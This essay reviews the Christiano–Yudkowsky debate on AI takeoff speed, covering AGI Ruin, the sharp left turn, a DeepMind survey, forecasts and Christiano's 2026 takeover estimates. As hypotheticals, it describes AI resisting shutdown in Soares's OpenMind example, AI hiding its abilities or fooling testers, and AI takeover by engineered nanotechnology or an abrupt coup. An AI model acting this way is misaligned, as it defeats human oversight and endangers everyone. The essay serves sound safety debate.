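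Christiano also assumed that he considered $1 billion training runs much more likely than Yudkowsky did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that models then in training cost close to that amount. Yudkowsky had not given a probability, so Christiano gets credit for the forecast but did not win a bet.

### Nvidia

Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI. In 2021 Christiano believed it was charging about ten times what its chips cost to make, and doubted this could last. He thought Nvidia had kept its lead because the market had been too small for rivals to bother. He expected that as AI grew, rivals would catch up, computing would get cheaper, and Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had acted on the same idea over the previous year, but would have done better to keep Nvidia, whose shares rose 70% while his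 other chip shares rose 50%.

Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own but said people should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. He asked for another company to compare. Christiano suggested TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, though both saw drawbacks in the comparison.

The forecast failed badly. From mid-September 2021 to the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose more than eightfold, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was about 65% in its 2022 financial year and 75% three years later. This means Nvidia went from selling its products for about 2.9 times what they cost to produce to selling them for about four times. These figures are lower than Christiano's estimate for AI chips because they cover all of Nvidia's products, but they rose when he had forecast a fall.

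He set no date for the markup to disappear, and competition has increased. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. But that deal came four years after he expected the lead to start eroding.

This miss matters more for takeoff than the one on Codex, because Christiano's view depended on large rewards attracting competitors and stopping anyone from getting far ahead. Nvidia's rewards were among the largest in business history, yet it kept its lead for years. Yudkowsky noticed the tension at the time and called the markup "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Part of Nvidia's advantage comes from software that customers already use and access to scarce manufacturing capacity, both of which are harder to copy than a research idea. Developers of AI models have had less such protection, and their rivals have usually caught up within months.

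## The 2022 essays on agreement and disagreement

In June 2022, four months after Christiano published the terms of the olympiad bet, he and Yudkowsky each wrote a long list of opinions about the danger from AI. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes 43 points about why he expected AGI to kill everyone. Two weeks later, Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Most of the items are about alignment, but many depend on how suddenly AI becomes powerful.

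### What Yudkowsky's list assumes about takeoff

Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try" (item 3), meaning the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure on that try.

A first critical try doesn't require a sudden takeoff. If AI became 1% more capable every week, there would still be a first week in which a failure would be fatal. But that week's AI would be almost the same as the previous week's, so safety methods that had worked before would probably work again. Yudkowsky therefore also needs reasons to think that the first dangerous AI will be very different from the last safe one. Several items provide them:

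- Item 1: AI will not stop at human level. AlphaZero passed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself.
- Item 10: developers can only train AI safely while it is weak, and have to hope that its good behavior carries over to dangerous levels of ability.
- Item 12: a more intelligent AI has options that a weaker one lacked, so it meets situations that its training did not cover.
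- Item 13: many problems will not appear until AI is dangerous.
- Item 14: an AI cannot seriously consider killing its operators until it has a realistic chance of succeeding.
- Item 15: AI will probably gain abilities quickly, and many safeguards may then fail at about the same time.

Item 13 includes a rough calculation about an AI that pretends to be better behaved than it is. If this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, about half of all alignment problems will appear after it. With 21 problems, for example, ten would first appear in AI that might already be fooling its testers.

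Item 15 relies on the comparison with human evolution, and item 22 on the idea that general intelligence has a simple core. In item 21, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behavior, because an AI can correct false beliefs when its predictions fail but gets no similar correction for bad goals.

He also argued that early, weak AI could not save anyone. In item 4 he guessed that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He concluded that the leading group has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI (item 6). His example, which he did not recommend, was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He thought that any AI strong enough for such an act would itself be dangerous (item 7), that it could not learn the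 necessary skills from millions of cheap and safe practice runs (item 11), and that people could not fully check its plan beforehand (item 30).

This argument gives little weight to the help AI could provide in many small pieces. If AI stays just below the dangerous level for several years, it can spend them testing other models, finding security flaws and suggesting alignment methods. Yudkowsky dismissed such help mainly because no single piece of it would stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

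### Christiano's agreements

Christiano accepted more of this than his reputation as a gradualist suggests. In agreement 2, he wrote that there might be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI, and that people would probably not reach a strong consensus until AI already posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year. This makes his 2021 view that AI would visibly speed up economic growth less reassuring, because people can see that happening and still disagree about whether AI will escape control.

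In agreement 7, Paul Christiano saw a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup that people would have little opportunity to resist. He thought AI that controlled weapons everywhere would come less than a year after AI that only did research. In agreement 8, he wrote that most intellectuals wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable. He expected this to take years rather than decades and saw "a real chance that it's months". He wrote in agreement 10 that AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

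All of this fits his 2021 argument about the crossover point, in which research starts with year-long doublings and runs away about two years later. One commenter on the 2022 essay, who expected a faster takeoff, estimated how long an approach to AI would take to go from being the industry's favorite to being able to destroy the world. The commenter thought a couple of years was plausible, no time at all was possible, and ten years was too long. Another reader pointed out that Christiano would probably not object to a couple of years. The two sides had come fairly close on the length of the last stage, but they still disagreed about what AI would be doing before it and whether people could use that AI to prepare.

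### Christiano's disagreements

Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them. Eight of them continue arguments from the 2021 chats:

| Disagreement | Christiano's claim | 2021 argument it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Before any AI can build decisive nanotechnology, weaker AI will transform research or kill people by ordinary means | A slightly worse AI comes first and has large effects |
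| 3 | Training weeds out AI that hides its abilities | Whether AI will bide its time |
| 4 | AI will improve itself through ordinary research and get better at it gradually | The crossover point |
| 7 | AI will help with alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous | Useful AI comes before overwhelming AI |
| 9 | Developers keep training AI as it gets smarter, so it never faces one drastic change | Continuous progress in capability |
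| 10 | Yudkowsky is overconfident about sharp gains and misapplies the primate analogy | Chimpanzees and humans |
| 12 | AGI will not come from a small group | Innovation or industry |
| 15 | Early AI will do large projects by combining skills it learned on small tasks | AI becomes useful in one domain after another |

Disagreement 2 concerns Yudkowsky's standard example of a takeover. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, persuades somebody to mix them, and so builds tiny self-copying machines that kill everyone at once. Christiano thought this might happen if somebody were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI, but that in reality weaker systems would come first and would already have changed the world. This is the basic argument of his 2018 essay, but it is less comforting here, because weaker AI might change the world by using less advanced technology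 to kill people.

In disagreement 4, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it was superhuman at anything else, including alignment research. If AI becomes superhuman at alignment research before that, people have less of the alignment problem to solve by themselves.

Christiano developed this point in disagreement 7. He expected AI to suggest ideas, find their flaws and propose changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly, so he concluded that self-improvement would not by itself make AI lethal.

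This is right only if AI helps both kinds of research about equally, and even then it does not make people safer. Suppose that without AI's help, alignment would take 20 years and dangerous AI would take ten. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes ten years and dangerous AI five, so alignment still comes too late. To finish at the same time, alignment research would have to speed up twice as much as AI research. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the essay in December 2023, thought AI might instead speed up AI research more than alignment research. Researchers can often define success in AI research precisely enough to train a model on it, which may be much harder to do for alignment.

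Kosoy also objected to disagreement 3. Christiano had argued that developers train AI to do impressive things, so an AI that held back would lose out to one that did not. Kosoy answered that an AI trained in an area with plenty of data would have to perform well there, but might fail on purpose in another area where nobody could train it directly. Christiano's argument is therefore weaker for skills that companies cannot train directly.

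Christiano agreed that there would be a first critical try. In disagreement 1, he accused Yudkowsky of moving from this claim to the much stronger one that people can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so their actual disagreement was about how useful this information would be.

Disagreement 16 deals with the problems that first appear after AI has learned to deceive. Christiano wrote that researchers can study deception in advance. The later problems make no difference unless researchers solve deception, and once they have, they can study those problems too. But Yudkowsky had already said that researchers might produce some problems early on purpose, and he doubted that they would foresee all the dangerous ones. Christiano's answer also works only if researchers have time between solving deception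 and facing the next lethal problem, which they would not have in a takeoff lasting a few days.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that some team's AI would one day start to work very well far outside its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world almost by itself. Soares called this sudden change a "sharp left turn" and expected the AI's good behavior to break down at the same time.

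Soares's example is a fictional company called OpenMind. Its AI follows instructions in games, lets certain characters switch it off, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable in new areas, and it starts to resist being switched off because it can now see that this would interfere with its goals. Soares thought that many kinds of training push an AI towards the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, but that nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers want.

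Soares explained that a sharp left turn does not require recursive self-improvement, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. This makes his prediction harder to test with the economic models of takeoff, which assume that AI speeds up AI research.

In an interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, separated the idea into three claims:

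1. AI goes through a rapid change in capability.
2. Existing alignment methods stop working when it does.
3. People cannot step in, for example by noticing the change early and stopping the training.

Only the claim about rapid change directly concerns takeoff speed. Alignment methods could also fail after years of small improvements, but gradual failure would give people more chances to notice and respond, so the third claim depends heavily on the first. Krakovna also found the original account vague because it relied on human evolution without explaining what would happen inside a machine learning system.

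*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review on LessWrong, considers the opposite view, that an AI's good behavior generalizes further than its abilities. The review attributes part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side imagines. This seems helpful, because a language model whose developers correct it after every few months of use is in a different position from an AI that learns alone for a long time. The reviewer still ended up mostly pessimistic.

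### Shah and the DeepMind survey

Rohin Shah wrote that he would have agreed with almost all of Christiano's essay even without knowing who wrote it. His exceptions include some points about takeoff. He had not studied the comparison with primates enough to hold a confident view on disagreement 10. He was also unsure about a thought experiment in disagreement 18, because he did not know what breeding people for obedience and friendliness would produce.

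Shah thought Christiano might have misread Yudkowsky in disagreement 15. Shah took Yudkowsky's item 11 to mean that an AI trained on small tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology or acquires the core of general intelligence and becomes dangerous. On this reading, combining small skills would not avoid the dilemma if the combination needed that core. Shah also objected to a claim in disagreement 22 that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete before it understood most of the world better than people do. Christiano agreed that the claim was wrong and withdrew it.

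In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of Yudkowsky's items in Krakovna's *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Some of them also explained their answers in writing. The table counts these written comments for the items closest to takeoff:

| Item of *AGI Ruin* | Agreed or mostly agreed | Unsure | Disagreed or mostly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
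| 1. AI will not stop at human level | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. There is one critical try | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. No weak AI can perform one | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 12. High intelligence is a drastic change | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 13. Many problems appear late | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14. Some problems appear only in dangerous settings | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 15. Fast gains break many safeguards at once | 3 | 1 | 0 |
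| 30. People cannot check a powerful enough plan | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The comments do not always reflect the whole team. For example, nobody who commented on item 15 rejected it outright, but it was among the most controversial items. Some disagreement is also missing from the answers, because people often accepted a statement but not what Yudkowsky concluded from it. Two of the four people who mostly agreed with the item about the critical try called it misleading and cited Christiano's disagreement 1.

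On item 15, one person expected AI development and the wider world to become very strange soon after AI reached roughly human level. Another wrote that fast "need not imply discontinuous". On item 12, the only commenter mostly disagreed because a sharp left turn seemed unlikely. The team named "Will capabilities increase smoothly?" as one of the issues behind its disagreements. It also asked whether AI would become useful for alignment before or after it could deceive people skillfully.

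The team objected most to the pivotal act. Its members agreed that somebody had to end the period of greatest danger, but thought regulation, cooperation between companies and better alignment research could do this without one dramatic act by a small group. Krakovna was more hopeful about cooperation among Western companies than about a worldwide agreement.

The survey shows that professional alignment researchers could take Yudkowsky's concerns seriously without accepting his account of takeoff. But it covers only eight people, all at DeepMind. Shah also worked there and may have been one of them, so his endorsement and the survey are not fully independent.

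In a later review of the survey, Krakovna wrote that AI's skill at deception so far seemed somewhat behind its usefulness for alignment. Models could already write tests for other models and criticize their answers. This supported Christiano's disagreement 7, though she warned that the order could change.

### Kosoy's combined model

Kosoy traced most of Christiano's disagreements to three sources: takeoff speed, confidence in aligning AI with existing methods, and standards of argument. She thought takeoff speed affected disagreements 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10, among others.

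Kosoy also showed how Christiano's own assumptions could lead to a sudden takeoff. He had modeled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is ability and t is time. Its solution is x = 1 / (T − t), which rises smoothly but becomes infinite at time T. He had also said that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and then overtakes it, so the best available performance never jumps. Kosoy combined these ideas by imagining one curve for AI that helps with ordinary research and another for AI designed to be extremely good at improving itself.

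For example, suppose the new kind of AI follows dx/dt = 10x², and overtakes the old kind when the old kind's ability, x, is five years from going to infinity. The time left is 1/x on the old curve and 1/(10x) on the new one. Since x is the same on both curves when they cross, the time left suddenly falls from five years to six months.

| Time | Ability of the new kind of AI, compared with the old |
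|---|---|
| 5 years before the crossing | 18% |
| 1 year before | 40% |
| 3 months before | 70% |
| At the crossing | 100% |
| 3 months after | 190% |

In this example, only the rate of improvement jumps. Anyone following the new approach while it was still behind could see it catching up for years, as long as its developers published their results, but people who watched only the best AI would see no sign of it until it took the lead. Christiano would expect investors to notice too and fund the new approach before then, which would make the change less abrupt.

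Kosoy expected such a change mainly because she thought AI still lacked several human abilities, and that adding them would take new ideas rather than many small improvements. For the same reason, she expected AGI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did. The leading systems of 2026 still descend from language models, so the second curve has not appeared. Her model could still be right, but nobody has measured how much better a new kind of AI would be at self-improvement.

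One reply to her review distinguished jumps before AI can do research by itself from a jump afterwards. Computing power and investment grow slowly, so progress could stay gradual until AI could do its own research. Such an AI would think much faster than people and might reach superintelligence within months. Steady progress up to that point would then be weak evidence about what comes next.

### Regrading the lists in 2026

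In April 2026 a LessWrong user who was not an alignment researcher compared *AGI Ruin* item by item with the AI of the day. The reviewer still agreed with most of it but came away less impressed by Yudkowsky's arguments and more impressed by Christiano's. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, another 2026 reassessment, uses Yudkowsky's list as a baseline for measuring the field's progress and describes much of that progress as recent.

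The reviewer thought that the fast gains predicted in item 15 had not arrived, and that AI had become more powerful gradually even though companies were already using it heavily in their own research. On item 12, the reviewer argued that alignment methods that worked on GPT-3 don't need to work on a much later model, because developers only have to handle the change from each model to the next.

One commenter answered that danger can appear suddenly even if ability rises at a constant rate. The commenter compared danger to a function that is zero for every negative input and then rises. If AI starts at −50 and gains one unit a month, danger stays at zero for 50 months. Only 46 months had passed between *AGI Ruin* and the review, so in this example the whole period would have looked safe. The numbers are made up, but the example shows why a safe record is weak evidence against a threshold.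 Arguing for a threshold would still require explaining where it lies.

Dividing one large improvement into ten small ones lowers the total risk only if each small one carries less than about a tenth of the original risk. Developers can learn between steps, which should help a lot as long as their tests still work. Another commenter doubted this, because some of the evidence that current models are safe comes from their being too weak to hide bad behavior, and that evidence gets less reliable with every improvement.

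Christiano did best on disagreement 15. By 2026, companies were training models on huge numbers of short tasks and then using them in longer projects alongside people, much as he had described. Cotra's 2020 report had already used an idea similar to time horizons, so the reviewer was too generous in crediting Christiano with anticipating them. Shah's reading of item 11 is still open, because no AI has yet built anything like the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's example.

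The longest argument in the comments was about disagreement 7. The reviewer pointed out that companies spend billions of dollars training AI in particular skills, and that those skills improve faster than others. Companies could therefore train AI to catch cheating by other models or to check whether a model had described its own actions accurately. A critic replied that companies had mostly trained AI to write software and do AI research, which brings the danger closer. The critic added that alignment also needs conceptual work, which models still did poorly and nobody could easily check. Another commenter cited automated research that had found new ways to attack language models, which safety researchers can use to test them. The critic did not think such results were central to aligning a superintelligence.

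METR's work from later in 2026 supports parts of both positions. If its estimate is right, AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the point at which Christiano expected it to help alignment greatly. But METR also found that models were poor at designing AI evaluations, which is an important part of safety research. Christiano was right that AI would be very useful before it could overpower everyone. His claim that it would help alignment as much as it helped AI research looks doubtful, at least for work whose quality is hard to judge.

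The reviewer also rejected item 30, which says that people cannot fully check a plan powerful enough to save the world. The reviewer argued that AI was already much better than they were at finding security flaws, yet could explain everything it had done. One reply was that people might need months or years to understand a design for something like destroying the world's GPUs, and that an AI trying to mislead them would be harder to check than an honest one. Mathematics partly supports Christiano here, since mathematicians can check proofs they could not have found. But a plan that affects the whole world lacks the clear standard of correctness that a proof has.

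Soares had said that his mind might change if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance which levels, so nobody can say that he has been proved wrong. Proving the Riemann hypothesis seems a reasonable candidate for such a level, because few people in 2022 would have expected an AI to do that while remaining unable to take over the world.

### Disagreements that do not depend on speed

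If Christiano and Yudkowsky had come to agree on a gradual takeoff, some of their other disagreements would have become much smaller, while others would have hardly changed:

| Effect of agreeing on a gradual takeoff | Christiano's disagreements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly settles them | 2, 4, 9, 10 | They are about whether intermediate AI will exist and whether change will be abrupt |
| Narrows them | 1, 3, 5, 7, 16 | More time helps, but only if people can trust and use what they learn |
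| Hardly changes them | 14, 18, 19, 20, 22 | They are about what training produces and whether people can understand or check it |

Disagreement 14, for example, is about how well researchers will understand what happens inside a neural network. More time would help them, but Yudkowsky thought that even discovering a weak AI's plan to kill people would not show anyone how to build a strong AI without such a plan. Disagreement 18 is about whether training an AI is more like natural selection or like breeding animals. Breeders choose the traits they want, and Christiano thought people bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the range of present human behavior. His argument would still apply if AI improved suddenly, but the friendliness might then have to last through a single step far beyond that range.

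Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about pivotal acts for more than one reason. A single company is more likely to be able to carry out such an act if it has suddenly pulled far ahead, so a gradual takeoff makes these plans less realistic. In disagreement 6, Christiano also objected that governments would see a company with that much power as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly they would respond. Christiano thought ordinary political influence was more likely to work than Yudkowsky did, a disagreement that the speed of takeoff would not settle.

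If Christiano had agreed that takeoff would be sudden, he would have had to accept that early AI would have little time to help, and he would have lost much of his reason for hope. Agreeing on a gradual takeoff would have changed less for Yudkowsky, since he expected the same outcome either way. Kosoy described Yudkowsky as someone who wanted to solve alignment on paper before building powerful AI. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect paper solutions to work either, and that humanity should "back off" and make people more intelligent before trying again.

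## How readers, forecasters and the participants judged the debate

Soon after MIRI published the first takeoff log, a LessWrong reader named Rafael Harth asked other readers whether it had changed their minds. They rated their views before and after reading on a scale from 1, for Christiano, to 9, for Yudkowsky. Thirty-five people answered:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 7 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 6.06 |

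Astral Codex Ten reports only the medians, which make the change look larger than it was. On average, readers moved by less than one point.

The respondents had read to the end of the third post in a long series and then followed a link in the comments, so they were hardly typical even of LessWrong readers. Many probably rated their earlier view from memory. The log was also one-sided. One reader had expected people to move slightly towards Christiano, and another asked why, since Yudkowsky made many arguments in the log and Christiano almost none. Christiano had already made his case in 2018 and spent most of the chat looking for a bet.

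Some readers were less impressed with Yudkowsky after the debate. One thought he was avoiding bets and making his theory impossible to disprove. Another said that the log had made his arguments look better, but that a careful reader should have moved away from his view because they would have expected a stronger case. Suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky a 50% chance of being right, and expects a convincing case 80% of the time if he is right and 40% of the time if he is wrong. An unconvincing case should lower that chance to 25%, even if it contains some good new points. Few people reason like this, so a survey taken just after a long argument for one side will usually favor that side.

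### The Metaculus question

Forecasters had been estimating the chance of a slow takeoff since March 2018. The Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's criterion word for word. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast was 69% in spring 2022, about four points lower than before the debate. Alexander thought the drop meant Yudkowsky had persuaded some people, but other news could have caused a change that small.

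By April 2025 the forecast had dropped to 57%, a much larger fall that the debate can hardly explain. It was still 57% that October, when only one more person had taken part, so it may be slow to reflect new events. Metaculus has two related questions, with these forecasts in autumn 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling? | 57% | 222 |
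| Eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling? | 61% | 45 |
| Any four-year doubling before 2050? | 43% | 92 |

The eight-year question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), tests Christiano's claim that the same pattern would hold at other scales. The forecast for the last question in the table, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), is hard to reconcile with the first question's. A slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling, and both questions are due to resolve in 2050, so a slow takeoff by then can't be more likely than a four-year doubling. The two groups of forecasters may disagree, or people may answer the first question as if it asked what will happen assuming growth explodes.

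Forecasters also have little reason to give weight to Yudkowsky's scenario, because nobody would be alive to score them. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, 30% to a fast one that people survive and 30% to a fast one that kills everyone. If they care only about scoring well, their best forecast for a slow takeoff is 40 / (40 + 30), or 57%. This matches the actual forecast only by coincidence, but the example shows how far a forecast could be from what forecasters believe.

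*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady progress can also fail Christiano's test, so if the question resolves to "no", that won't prove that AI improved suddenly.

### What the summaries left out

The logs are long, and many people know the debate only from summaries. Alexander warned that he would tell the story "as if it all happened at once". His section on self-improvement combines remarks from different years into what reads like a conversation: Yudkowsky's 2013 objection to Kurzweil, Christiano's answer from his 2018 essay, and Yudkowsky's reply, "Oh, come on," from his 2021 commentary on that essay.

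Alexander also wrote that the olympiad bet was about AI winning "before 2025". The terms included the 2025 contest, which decided the bet, so anyone relying on his summary would have thought Yudkowsky had lost when 2025 began. Yudkowsky won about seven months later. Alexander found the live debate disappointing because both men were "on their best behavior, by which I mean boring". That is a fair description of the live exchange, but the commentary that came before it was angry.

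His verdict was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally." He was describing the audience's views rather than judging the arguments. Most forecasters still expected a slow takeoff, but opinion had moved towards Yudkowsky. Harth's survey fits only the second half of the verdict, since its median ended up on Yudkowsky's side.

Alexander mostly sided with Christiano on the arguments themselves. He thought Yudkowsky was inconsistent to reject analogies and then keep returning to chimpanzees, and he said Christiano had persuaded him not to give that comparison much weight. He compared AI progress to a gently sloping plateau that someone has followed for a thousand miles. Even if the traveler had passed three cliffs, Alexander would want specific evidence before believing that a bigger one lay just out of sight.

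Rohin Shah's summary covers the log in which Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss how hard alignment is, though it is often grouped with Alexander's. The participants saw a draft, and *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) begins with a discussion of the summaries of that debate. The published version, Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), sets out Yudkowsky's case in four numbered steps. This is much easier to follow than the transcript, but it gives his argument a fixed order, although he had asked people not to treat any one argument as his main one.

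Shah added his own opinion on takeoff. He agreed that AI would eventually make plans powerful enough to be dangerous, but expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they produced such plans. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from rules of thumb to real planning. Shah wished the two had spent more time on whether AI could do better alignment research before it became dangerous, a question Christiano and Yudkowsky took up in their lists that summer.

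Another summary, written for the Berkeley competition and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers the group discussion of gradualism. Its author, who first came across the debate through Alexander's post, sorted ten days of overlapping conversation into historical examples, startups and differences between people, and admitted that these divisions were somewhat artificial. The summary presents gradualism and catastrophism as opposite ends of a spectrum, which hides how much probability Christiano gave to the other side.

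It also describes reactions to Gato, a DeepMind system from May 2022 that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier by about ten years. Some people on LessWrong called Gato a gut shock, and others said it was three years overdue. The author thought either side could cite Gato as support, because it could be seen as a weak version of general AI or as not general in any way that mattered.

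### Whether a smooth takeoff is safer

Alexander ended with the view of Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon and later campaigned against the term "slow takeoff". Arnold thought some people agreed with Christiano because a smooth takeoff sounded more comfortable, and used this as an excuse not to plan for the hardest problems. He thought a smooth takeoff might be more frightening than the sudden one Yudkowsky expected. The situation would keep changing, so a plan that makes sense today may be useless by the time anyone can carry it out. Fairly dull AI systems might also kill everyone before a superintelligence exists, and people who prevented that would still have to deal with the superintelligence.

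*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, for much the same reasons as Christiano. It adds that if progress is continuous, developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, for example GPT-5 to align GPT-6.

Both arguments can be right. Arnold shows that a gradual takeoff has dangers of its own and makes planning harder, but he does not show that a sudden one would be safer. Few plans for a sudden takeoff seem good enough to make up for losing the chance to learn from mistakes.

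### Christiano's complaint about predictions

In 2023 Christiano complained that people who expected a fast takeoff were "not owning the predictions of their view", and said Yudkowsky in particular had frustrated him. He proposed using revenue as a test. In a slow takeoff, general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. In a fast takeoff they would earn less, and he assumed the final figure could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Every step that passes without an explosion rules out a sixth of the fast scenarios:

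| Annual revenue reached | Fast scenarios ruled out | Evidence for slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | 1 to 1 |
| $1 billion | One third | 1.5 to 1 |
| $100 billion | Two thirds | 3 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | Five sixths | 6 to 1 |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in a little over $100 billion a year, so the evidence should now favor a slow takeoff by 3 to 1. Someone who started with a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and updated only on this evidence should now be at about 12%.

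Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to bring the sudden change, denied that his view predicted anything about revenue. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which nobody faults for not predicting the half-life of tritium. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s.

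Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed always implies some prediction of this kind, because if ordinary AI transforms the world first, the takeoff is slow. He asked where Byrnes expected ordinary AI to level off, and why it could earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

Byrnes was right about the arithmetic. Christiano had chosen the even spread himself, and $100 billion is no evidence against someone who had always expected ordinary AI to level off above $1 trillion. But Christiano was right to ask for a number, because without one, defenders of a fast takeoff can say they expected whatever revenue AI brings in.

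### Whether the main claim has been tested

Some people on LessWrong thought it was too early to judge. One commenter pointed out that world output had not doubled or even noticeably departed from its trend, so takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun and nobody could know how fast it would be. Another replied that takeoff had begun in an unexpected form, because programs short of AGI were already better than most people in some areas and were speeding up work in programming and mathematics.

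The first commenter replied by quoting Christiano's essay, in which extremely powerful AI arrives in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". Christiano had given growth of around 50% a year as an example. The commenter concluded that if takeoff had begun in an ordinary economy, Christiano should call it fast. This seems right under Christiano's criterion, unless growth speeds up a great deal before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

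Someone else offered to bet at 2-to-1 odds that Christiano's central prediction would fail. This commenter was mildly surprised that progress had been smooth so far, but had always expected sudden change to come only once AI could do AI research. A critic replied, as Alexander had in 2022, that little should change when AI takes over the last fraction of a person's work.

People also disagree about what the fast side predicted. One commenter recalled that in 2018 or 2019 it seemed completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anyone had seen anything comparable. The commenter had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writing and would have made bad forecasts by trusting it. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky was openly undecided about takeoff speed in a 2008 paper, though he stressed the need to prepare for the fastest plausible case. Readers could easily assume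 that the case he wanted them to prepare for was the one he thought most likely.

Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, would prefer people to rely less on the idea of takeoff speed, because "fast" and "slow" are unclear and have several competing definitions. The usual meanings have drifted. One recent critic of Byrnes described a "slower takeoff" as lasting roughly six months to a few years, which would leave little or no time for a four-year doubling.

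In the later *My AI Opinions*, Alexander discusses how long AI would take to spread through the economy after AGI. He notes that an AGI could help companies adopt it by setting up their systems and planning how to train their staff. But he calls regulation "a very strong argument" for a longer delay, and much of the probability he gives to a delay of more than three years comes from it. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view of the economy than Alexander's 2022 summary was, although a long delay after AGI is not evidence of how quickly AI itself improves.

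### Christiano's changing forecasts

Christiano has come to see a fast takeoff as more likely. In 2021 he gave it about a 30% chance, and he later raised that to 40–50%. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter who had spoken to him a few days earlier wrote that Christiano now gave a slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. This figure is secondhand but continues the earlier trend. The commenter still thought Christiano had predicted events slightly better than Yudkowsky, and mentioned the olympiad bet Christiano had lost.

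This seems to conflict with Christiano's revenue test, which should have made him more confident of a slow takeoff. The likely explanation is that he now expects powerful AI much sooner. In the comments on his 2022 list of disagreements, he gave about a 15% chance of a singularity, or runaway technological growth, by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Another commenter told him that if he raised the 2030 figure to 50%, he would also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and power concentrated in fewer hands.

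By November 2026 Christiano's forecasts were far more urgent. He gave that year's Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, on November 9–11 (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began with the point he considered most important, a high risk that AI will take over within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than one person has of stopping the US military.

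He has also put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years, assuming AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In a podcast interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

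A slow takeoff would be unlikely in the scenario that last estimate describes. World output has grown by about 3% a year since late 2023. To double over the four years to late 2027, it would have to grow by about 83% in the final year. So if superintelligence arrives by then and soon causes explosive growth, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by Christiano's criterion, though it could still count as slow if the economy took several years to respond. His one-in-three estimate could therefore account for more than half of the 60% he reportedly no longer gives to a slow takeoff.

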